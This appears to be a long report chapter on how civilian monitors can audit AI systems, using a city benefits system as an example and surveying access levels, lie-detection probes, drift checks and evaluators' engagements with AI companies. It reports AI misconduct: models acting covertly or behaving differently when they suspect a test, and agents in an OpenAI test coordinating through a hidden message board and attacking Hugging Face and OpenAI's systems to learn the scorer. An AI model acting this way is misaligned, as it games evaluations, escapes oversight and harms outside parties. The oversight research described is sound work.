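A probe given 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored slightly higher than a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers (0.92 against 0.90). The 0.90 score relied on word probabilities, a form of grey-box access. Black-box access provides only the text, and with text alone the score was 0.86. Nearly all the benefit of access to internal layers came from the first layer added, the one closest to the output. Larger probes helped only a little.

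These scores fell when the researchers tested the probes on three kinds of lie that were not in the training data: denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately picking a wrong answer, and a model misdescribing its own character. With full access and all the data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately wrong answers, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results worse, and so did more access for some kinds of lie. The probes may have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to deceive, rather than when it is saying something false.

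Nobody will have told the benefits system to lie, so a monitor should expect something closer to the lower figure. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose the system writes 10,000 letters a month and 100 of them give a false reason. A detector that caught 90 of these and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the honest letters would raise 495 false alarms. If a letter says that the city refused a claim because a payslip was missing, the monitor would learn more by adding the payslip to a test copy of the claim and seeing whether the decision changes.

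#### How far the results reach

The classifiers in the fairness and substitution tasks were tiny and artificial, with five input variables each, whereas a real benefits system might use hundreds. The lie detection task used real language models, but only ones with public weights, and its short test conversations were unlike casework. Goyal and colleagues also point out that their probes set a lower limit, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The exact numbers therefore won't carry over to a city's benefits office. The general pattern seems more likely to, because it has a simple explanation in the fairness and substitution tasks. The outputs contain all the information about a gap between outputs, but none about which claim the vendor really used.

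### The case for deeper access

The strongest demands for white-box access come from people who test the most advanced models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model, something ordinary black-box access doesn't allow. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed its remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such remarks.

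Apollo Research says that reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. When Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5 per cent of cases, but the model said so in only 0.8 per cent. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have the model's full reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and any tool the company uses to make a model believe that a test is a real situation. In general, it says outsiders should get whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show they don't need it.

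Apollo Research earns its income from this kind of evaluation, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Its evidence is still good, and the o3 experiment is hard to dismiss. But the results of Goyal and colleagues suggest some caution about relying on that access, because a detector that reads activations may work only for the kind of deception it was trained on.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to benefits claims. A statistical scoring model can't detect that it is being tested, but a language model that reads whole applications might, especially if the monitor's invented claimants all share an obviously fake address. The monitor can reduce this risk by copying the style, spelling mistakes and missing pages of real applications, which costs much less than access to activations. Apollo Research's argument is much more relevant if the system acts as an agent, for example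 by writing to employers and changing records.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, make a broader case. They argue that deeper access reduces mistakes in both directions, because evaluators miss fewer dangers and also raise fewer false alarms. They separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for the work, and propose three levels:

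| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with much greater abilities than the last |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the evaluation |

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, may be nearly impossible to find from outside, even for someone who has read all the training data. Goyal and colleagues say an auditor can sometimes trade access, data and computing power for one another. The two views are compatible, since whether the trade works depends on what the monitor is trying to find out. More queries can make up for limited access when a monitor measures a fairness gap, but not when it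 looks for a backdoor or a substituted answer.

### What developers stand to lose

Developers object to deeper access because of trade secrets, security and personal data. Some of these objections have been opportunistic. Casper and colleagues record that Google, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Google had a point about trained models, since source code alone shows little about how they behave, but that is a reason to give auditors access to the model itself rather than limit them to testing inputs and outputs.

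The worry about trade secrets has a technical basis. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design. With activations and gradients, an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how between them. There is a security risk too, because details of a model's safety filters would help anyone who wanted to get around them.

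Governments also use the security argument, and sometimes exaggerate it. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes an official report claiming that anyone who knew BOSCO's code could attack government systems, mine cryptocurrency and reach the tax agency's data. The National Court accepted the report, but the Supreme Court later overturned its ruling. By then Civio had shown that the program was refusing the discount to people entitled to it.

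Privacy is the objection a city should take most seriously, because the people at risk are the claimants the monitor is supposed to protect. The data behind a benefits model may include thousands of people's health and family histories. Rotterdam accidentally released its training data to reporters, which helped their investigation but exposed the records of the people in it. A monitor can avoid this problem by testing the model on invented claims, which contain no real people's data.

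#### Ways to look without taking a copy

Several safeguards would let an outsider examine a model without being able to steal it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors use an interface to run almost any analysis of the model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers. They admit that nobody has fully worked out how to make this both flexible and secure. Under another proposal, auditors write their tests using a mock version of the model, and the tests are then run on the real one. If the company runs them, the monitor must again trust it to report the results accurately.

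The alternative is for monitors to work in a secure room at the company, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, logs of which files an evaluator opened, and a named contact at the company. Non-disclosure agreements usually come with all of these.

Such an agreement is awkward for a civilian monitor, whose purpose is to tell the public what it finds. A financial auditor can keep nearly everything confidential and publish a short opinion. A civil society group could agree to keep the weights and training data confidential, but it would need to be free to publish its conclusions. The contract terms proposed earlier for the benefits system make this distinction for secret passages in documents, and the city could extend it to anything the monitor sees in a secure room.

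Most civil society groups also wouldn't know what to do with a model's activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information can't create trust by itself, because much of that information is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. It recommends that governments require audits when they buy advanced AI, with especially strong requirements in fields like health and defence. A city could combine the two approaches. The monitor would do the black-box testing itself, and if it found something it couldn't explain, it could send in a specialist under a confidentiality agreement and publish the specialist's answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should adjudicate when a developer objects to a particular request, and the adjudicator in the benefits contract could do this too.

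### The duties that black-box access can support

For the benefits system, the monitor's possible duties divide as follows.

| Duty | Is black-box access enough? | What else the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure whether the system treats groups differently | Yes | Thousands of queries |
| Check whether one detail changed a claimant's result | Yes | The claimant's file and consent |
| Check that a repair worked | Yes | New test claims that the vendor hasn't seen |
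| Find rare faults | Partly | The system's scores, and complaints from claimants |
| Confirm that the test copy is the system in use | No | A copy on the city's computers, or live decisions to compare |
| Explain why a fault arose and who should have caught it | No | Training data, design documents and internal tests |
| Rule out hidden behaviour | No | White-box access, and even that may not be enough |

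Black-box access thus covers most of what a claimant would want a monitor to do. With it, a monitor can establish that the system stops valid claims, and whose, without the vendor revealing its weights or code. But this access isn't enough to establish whether the vendor was careless. Cen and Alur note that much of American law considers intent when deciding who is at fault, and intent doesn't show up in a model's answers. The monitor would need the vendor's documents for that, so the tender file still matters, though mostly once the monitor has found a fault.

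No civilian monitor should promise to rule out hidden behaviour. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say that auditors could rule out serious deception by the company they are auditing only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible for anyone.

The draft contract for the benefits system let the monitor submit invented claims to a copy of the system and keep the results. This right would be much more useful if the copy also returned the score behind each decision, accepted at least 20,000 test claims a month, and ran on computers that the city controls. A vendor that relies on another company's remote model may be unable to meet the last condition. The monitor would then have to send some of its invented claims through the public application form, and the city would have to agree to cancel any resulting payments.

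## How to watch a system that keeps changing

A test copy can show how the benefits system treats invented claims on the day of the test. The monitor also needs to know how the live system treats real claimants for as long as the city uses it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust the model and the software around it, and people start using the system differently. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions end. If the city's website says the system passed a fairness test in March, it should name the version that passed, and the city should remove the statement when it stops using that version.

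### The records a monitor needs

A system in use leaves several kinds of record, and they expose different failures.

| Record | What it should contain | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Every claim's outcome, date and score, the details the system used, and the model version | Wrong decisions, and groups with unusually high refusal rates |
| Version history | Which model, settings and instructions were running on each date | A fault that began with an update |
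| Notices of updates | What the vendor plans to change, and its test results | A change that the city accepted without checking |
| Incident records | Known faults, when someone noticed them, and what happened next | A fault that the city or vendor knew about and left in place |
| Override records | Decisions that staff reversed, and how long they spent on each file | Staff who approve everything, or who quietly correct the same fault every week |
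| Complaints and appeals | Claimants' own accounts | Mistakes that the city's records count as correct decisions |

The monitor learns most by reading the complaints, version history, decision log and incident records together. Suppose complaints from seasonal workers double in May. The version history shows that a new model went live on 3 May, and the decision log shows refusals of people with irregular wages rising in the same week. Caseworkers in one district office have been reversing these refusals by hand, but the incident records don't mention it. The monitor can now tell the city when the fault began and which claims to reopen. It can also ask why nobody in that office reported the problem when its caseworkers had noticed it.

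Existing contract terms cover some of this. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the European Commission's model clauses require the system to keep logs automatically, for a period consistent with people's right to see their own data. Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, objects that the clauses leave the substance of record-keeping to the "state of the art" and to standards that don't exist yet. A vendor could probably satisfy such a clause with a log that omits the model's version number, and then nobody could connect a fault to an update. A city would do better to specify in the contract what each record must contain.

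### How many records to read

Suppose a fault affects 0.5 per cent of decisions, or 50 of the city's 10,000 claims a month, and the monitor reads 300 randomly chosen records. Each record has a 99.5 per cent chance of being free of the fault, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 0.78

The monitor would miss the fault in more than one month out of five. It would have to read about 598 records to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

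That assumes the reader recognises the fault whenever it appears. If readers notice it only seven times in ten, checking 300 records gives a 65 per cent chance of finding it, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 855 records. A reader who finds the fault still knows little about how common it is. Three faulty records among 598 would be consistent with a true rate from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent, or roughly 10 to 150 claimants a month.

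Comparing two groups takes more records but much less reading, because the log already lists the refusals. Suppose the city, counting decisions by both software and staff, refuses 20 per cent of claimants with steady wages and 25 per cent of those with irregular wages. The monitor accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). From each group it needs about

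n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance and power.

The monitor could send more invented claims, but it has to wait for people to file real ones. If one claimant in ten has irregular wages, the city receives 1,000 such claims a month, so the 1,090 it needs take a little over a month to arrive. If the monitor compares them with all the other claims in the log instead of an equal number, it needs only about 650, which arrive in three weeks. For a group that makes up one claimant in a hundred, even this comparison takes about six months.

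#### Who draws the sample

The monitor should choose the records itself, even if it trusts the city, because officials can skew a sample without meaning to. Suppose they leave out claims under appeal because staff are still using those files, and 40 of the 50 faulty decisions are under appeal. The fault then affects only about 0.1 per cent of the remaining files, and the monitor's chance of finding it in 598 records falls from 95 per cent to 45 per cent.

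Starting from a complete list would be safer. At the end of each month, the city sends the monitor the reference number of every decision, without personal details and without waiting for a request. The monitor checks the length of the list against the number of decision letters the city posted, then picks reference numbers at random and asks for those files. If the city can't produce some of them, the monitor reports how many.

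Someone could still alter a file between the decision and the request. To guard against this, the city's computers can send the monitor a nightly digital fingerprint of the log, a short code calculated from its contents. The code reveals nothing about the claimants, but if anyone later changes an entry, the log will no longer match it.

### When the vendor changes the model

All these calculations assume that the records come from one system. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through the count, the earlier records describe a system that the city no longer uses.

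Combining the two sets can be worse than starting again. Suppose the old model produced the five-point gap in refusals and the new one produces no gap. A sample drawn half from each would show a gap of about 2.5 points, which is wrong for both models, and detecting a gap that small takes about 4,200 records per group. Each update therefore restarts the count, and if the vendor updates the system every month, the monitor may never complete a count for the smaller groups.

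The monitor can save some of its earlier work by running the same stored claims through both versions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines behavioural drift as the probability that the outcome of a request changes between versions:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

If the outcome changes for only 0.5 per cent of the stored claims in each group, neither group's refusal rate on those claims can have moved by more than half a point. A gap of five points would therefore still be at least four points, so the old count remains useful. If 10 per cent of outcomes change, the gap could have disappeared, and the old count is no longer useful.

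This reasoning applies to real claimants only if the stored claims resemble current ones. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh set, which also makes it harder for a vendor to prepare for the test. The measure detects only changes in outcome, so it would show no drift if a system refused the same people as before but began giving them false reasons.

Language models also sometimes give different answers to the same question without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks between March and June 2023. The researchers also asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers differed 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in the other. The monitor should therefore run the stored claims through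 the old version twice before testing the new one. If the old version's answers differ on 3 per cent of claims, a drift of 3 per cent after an update is no reason for alarm.

The comparison also requires the old version, so the contract should keep both versions running for a while. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F*, a procurement guide for American criminal justice agencies, recommends terms that would help: the vendor gives notice of any change and validates the system again after each update, and the agency can refuse an update that alters the system's risks.

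But a city can't refuse updates forever. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing commercial AI systems, reports that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. A benefits system built on such a model would have its model replaced six to nine times in ten years, even if the city turned down every optional update.

#### Updates that nobody announces

A vendor can give notice only of changes it knows about. *AI Assurance* reports that providers sometimes update a model without publishing what they changed, and the vendor's own software may look the same afterwards. The version history would then have no entry for the day the system began to behave differently.

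In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) came across a change of this kind while studying how ChatGPT responds to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. The tests started from only 14 scenarios. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also points out that studies like this one don't state how small a change they could reliably detect, though that matters less when the change is a complete reversal.

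Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT behaves differently depending on how it is accessed. Most researchers test it through a programmers' interface (an API), while the public uses a website. The older model, ChatGPT-4o, showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, although OpenAI's documentation describes the API version as a way to evaluate the website's behaviour. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website showed more harmful behaviour. The test copy of the benefits system might also differ from the live system, and nobody could predict in which direction.

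A monitor can detect some unannounced changes very cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. With the reply, some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, expressed as logarithms. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over a batch of requests and compare the result with an earlier batch. They then shuffle the two batches together many times, split them at random, and count how often the difference is at least as large. If that rarely happens, something has probably changed.

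They ran such checks every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints (the addresses where providers offer their models) and found at least 36 likely changes. At the provider that made changes most often, each endpoint changed about twice a year. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking hourly costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

A civil society group could certainly afford this check, but the check can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it doesn't show whether any claimant is worse off. It works only where the provider returns probabilities, which 23 per cent of the endpoints on one large marketplace did. A monitor that applied a 5 per cent significance level to every hourly check would get more than 400 false alarms a year, so it needs a far stricter threshold. A monitor that used the check carefully would know when to run its stored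 claims again.

### Tests that a model recognises

Live records have another advantage over test claims if the system uses a language model, because such models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked which was which. All 12 did much better than chance, and the newest model from each large American company did better than its predecessors.

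Li and colleagues measured only whether a model can answer that question, not whether it considers the question without being asked or acts on the answer. There is some evidence that the answer affects behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic made its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model less likely to remark that it was in a test. The model then behaved worse in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

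Developers check whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety evaluations with the rate in ordinary use. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did. All six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) had internal activity that distinguished tests from real use.

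The monitor can make a similar comparison without looking inside the model. Suppose the live system refuses 25 per cent of real claims from people with irregular wages, but the test copy refuses only 10 per cent of invented claims written to resemble them. Either the invented claims are unrealistic, the copy differs from the live system, or the model behaves differently when tested. Even if the monitor cannot tell which, it would know not to rely on the invented claims.

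#### How far to trust written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the benefits system does this, the decision log could include the reasoning, and a monitor without technical training would naturally start there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) presents monitoring a model's written reasoning as promising but imperfect, and warns that this method may be fragile.

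The latest evidence supports the warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) covers the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the most advanced models before release. It reports that many of the properties that let an overseer catch a model doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

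This research is mainly about AI agents that work alone on long tasks, so the danger may be smaller for a system that sorts benefits claims. Even so, the monitor should use the system's written reasoning only as a lead. If 50 refusals mention the same missing document, the monitor should find out whether claimants left it out. Even if the reasoning shows no sign of a problem, the monitor still has to check the decision against the file.

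### Reading other people's files

To recheck a decision, someone has to read payslips, medical letters and details of family life. Claimants gave this information to the city to get a benefit, and most have never heard of the monitor. European data protection law requires a legal ground for sharing it, with stricter conditions for health data.

Asking each claimant for consent works well for people who bring a complaint but badly for a random sample, because those who agree will differ from those who don't. If 60 per cent of people with a faulty decision consented and only 30 per cent of everyone else did, a fault rate of 0.5 per cent would look like 1 per cent.

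The city could instead appoint the monitor as its "processor", the European legal term for an organisation that handles personal data on someone else's behalf. But a processor must follow the city's instructions about the data, which is hard to combine with independence. A law that assigns the monitor to review decisions would be much better, though a city may not have the power to pass one.

Removing personal details reduces the risk but makes the monitor's work somewhat harder. The Council on Criminal Justice mentions two standard techniques for data that a vendor shares. One is k-anonymity, which requires every record to match at least k − 1 others on details that could identify someone, such as age, district and occupation. If k is 10, and only three women over 60 in a district do seasonal farm work, the city must blur or delete their records. The monitor then loses detail about unusual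 claims, which the system is most likely to get wrong.

The other technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to published statistics so that no individual's record noticeably changes the result. At a common setting, the noise added to a simple count is typically one or two people. This hardly affects a monthly total of 500 stopped claims, but it could turn a count of two into zero. Differential privacy is useful for the figures the monitor publishes, but it doesn't help when the monitor has to read a file.

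A secure room like those proposed for examining models is probably the best way to give the monitor access to the files. The monitor's readers would work on the city's computers, with names and addresses hidden, and leave with only their notes on each decision. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but a monitor would then have to check the summaries as well.

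Comparing refusal rates requires only the outcome, the date, the model version and the claimant's group, not the files. The city could release these four fields from the log with much less risk, and keep them after it has deleted the rest. Keeping them matters for small groups, because a six-month comparison is impossible if the city deletes its logs after three months.

### The people who would do the work

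At 15 minutes each, reading 598 records takes about 150 hours, or one person's working month. Having two people read every record independently doubles the staff time.

A second person needs to read some of the files, because readers disagree. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade the same chatbot conversations, and the assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Benefits decisions follow written rules, so two experienced readers should agree more often, but the monitor ought to check. A second reader could take 100 of the files, which would add 25 hours and give a rough rate of disagreement.

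These readers need to know the benefits rules, so welfare advisers and retired caseworkers would do the job better than most computer scientists. The monitor also needs a part-time data analyst to draw the samples, compare refusal rates and run the stored claims after each update. Someone has to receive complaints and keep in touch with claimants, and a lawyer should be available when the city or vendor refuses access. Two or three full-time posts might be enough, with an AI specialist on call.

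An audit of a model developer would demand far more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that organisations lacking it form consortia or hire subcontractors. Similarly, if five cities buy the same benefits system, their monitors could share one analyst to check for unannounced changes on behalf of all five. Each city would still need its own readers, since the claimants and local rules differ.

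The posts would also have to last. A volunteer can inspect a road on a few Saturdays, but the vendor will update the benefits system on its own schedule for ten years, and monitors will be busiest in the month after a large update. A group that loses its only analyst could still have all its access rights but nobody to use them.

### When the records are secret

Military AI is the hardest case for a monitor, because the operator can lawfully keep nearly everything secret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of US strikes on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the US command was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Maven uses Anthropic's Claude, among other AI tools, to generate and rank targets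 and help match weapons to them.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, because the company had no access and did not know "exactly how these models were used". He also said the company's principle is that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought it had been followed. The Next Web rightly objects that he couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used the model.

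Anthropic was closer to its customer than most model developers are. It had won a $200 million Pentagon contract of its own in 2025, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), but it evidently could not see individual uses. A public database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was no more informative. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) lists the strike as an AI incident on the basis of a news article, while noting uncertainty about how the AI was used.

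A civilian monitor could in principle see more than the developer, because the useful records belong to whoever operates the system. In the benefits example, a monitor with the decision log knows whom the city refused, while the company that made the underlying model doesn't. For Maven, the equivalent records would show which targets the software proposed, how old the information about each target was, who approved the target and how long the approval took.

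Approval times would be particularly useful. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers presumably worked in parallel, so the average doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed a particular target. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, told reporters that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". Override records are the obvious way to check whether this is happening, both in an army and in a benefits office.

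No ordinary contract clause would open these records to a civil society group, since the deployment is classified. In *When the Guardrails Come Off*, Ryan (2026) writes that the public has no independent way to tell whether the safeguards in military AI contracts are working. He proposes security-cleared technical review bodies with the authority to check. Such a body could read the logs, but the state would decide who gets clearance and what they may publish, so it would resemble a government inspector much more than a civilian monitor.

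Ryan also wants developers to report publicly which safeguards their government contracts include and which they have waived. A civilian monitor could use those reports. It could also watch the armed forces' unclassified systems, such as payroll or recruitment software, much as it would watch a city's.

Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot about a strike without a right of access. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations investigated the attack on the school and concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. But only the operator's records could show whether software had proposed the school as a target.

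## What outside evaluators of AI have been allowed to see and say

Security-cleared reviewers of military AI are still only a proposal, but some AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their internal models and records. These visits are the closest AI has to a resident monitor. The best documented involve METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models and usually publishes the terms of its access.

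### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment" between 16 February and 16 March. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's full written reasoning, and told METR in confidence how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very robust.

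METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could repeat. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. This was an improvement on previous arrangements, which had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

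Other terms of the pilot favoured the companies. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could withdraw for any reason, including that METR had found something wrong, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. In an integrity pact, by contrast, the monitor may withdraw to warn the public.

METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It accepted many redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. One reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right, although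 the companies presumably wanted at least a credible outsider to vouch for them.

An Anthropic employee arranged for a researcher from METR, a research group, to spend three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. METR published the results in March and reported several new weaknesses. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes the researcher as calling one of them "a pretty severe vulnerability". In October METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research. Three weeks is long enough to find weaknesses in a system, but the company can change the system after the test ends.

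### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages for one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

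Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, such as what instructions the agents had received and whether they tried to hide what they did. METR had suggested versions of six of these in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own response had worked.

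OpenAI also set the period that the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood were to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI says agents broke into the company's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, so the investigators did not examine that activity.

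#### What the investigators had to work with

The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board.

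METR then checked the new set of transcripts for gaps by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

A civilian monitor could repeat this check without technical skill by collecting 100 refusal letters from claimants and looking for each decision in the city's log. If it finds all 100, and the letters are a fair sample, it can be 95 per cent confident that the log omits less than about 3 per cent of refusals.

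Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free credits from the company. But 122 of the 1,196 transcripts came from agents running on that model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. A monitor that uses AI to read case files should probably choose a model from a company it isn't monitoring, and would have to pay for that model itself.

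#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR says at the start of its report that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. One of OpenAI's redactions limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

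METR also discloses that, while drafting, its staff knew a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions. They stand by their findings and call the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an air crash.

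OpenAI gave the investigators more than the law required, but less than METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in did not trigger a mandatory report under California's law on advanced AI, which defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The investigators could not run every model involved or search the training data for similar incidents, both of which are among METR's requirements as listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

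### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research took much longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

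*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the evaluators still couldn't use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models without restriction.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The public can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether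 a finding depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR had reviewed another part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether. The table compares the four sets of terms.

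| Engagement | What the evaluators saw | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies | Internal models, their reasoning and confidential information | Redact its own information, or leave silently | Removed some supporting detail |
| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | Redact anything non-public beyond the basic terms | Limited direct quotations to thirty, among other cuts |
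| Review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Redact the review or veto it | Removed nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | Redact anything non-public, but not the fact of redaction | Removed most of the key evidence |

The difference between the last two rows may reflect how much the evaluators saw, so it isn't evidence that a veto works better. The misalignment review relied on a single document, which probably contained little that Anthropic needed to hide. The evaluators on the longer assessment saw far more, and a company will want to remove more from a report by someone who has seen more. A civilian monitor with deeper access should likewise expect the vendor to call more of its evidence secret, and it will have a greater need for the right to disclose that the vendor has done so.

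#### When the private version says more than the public one

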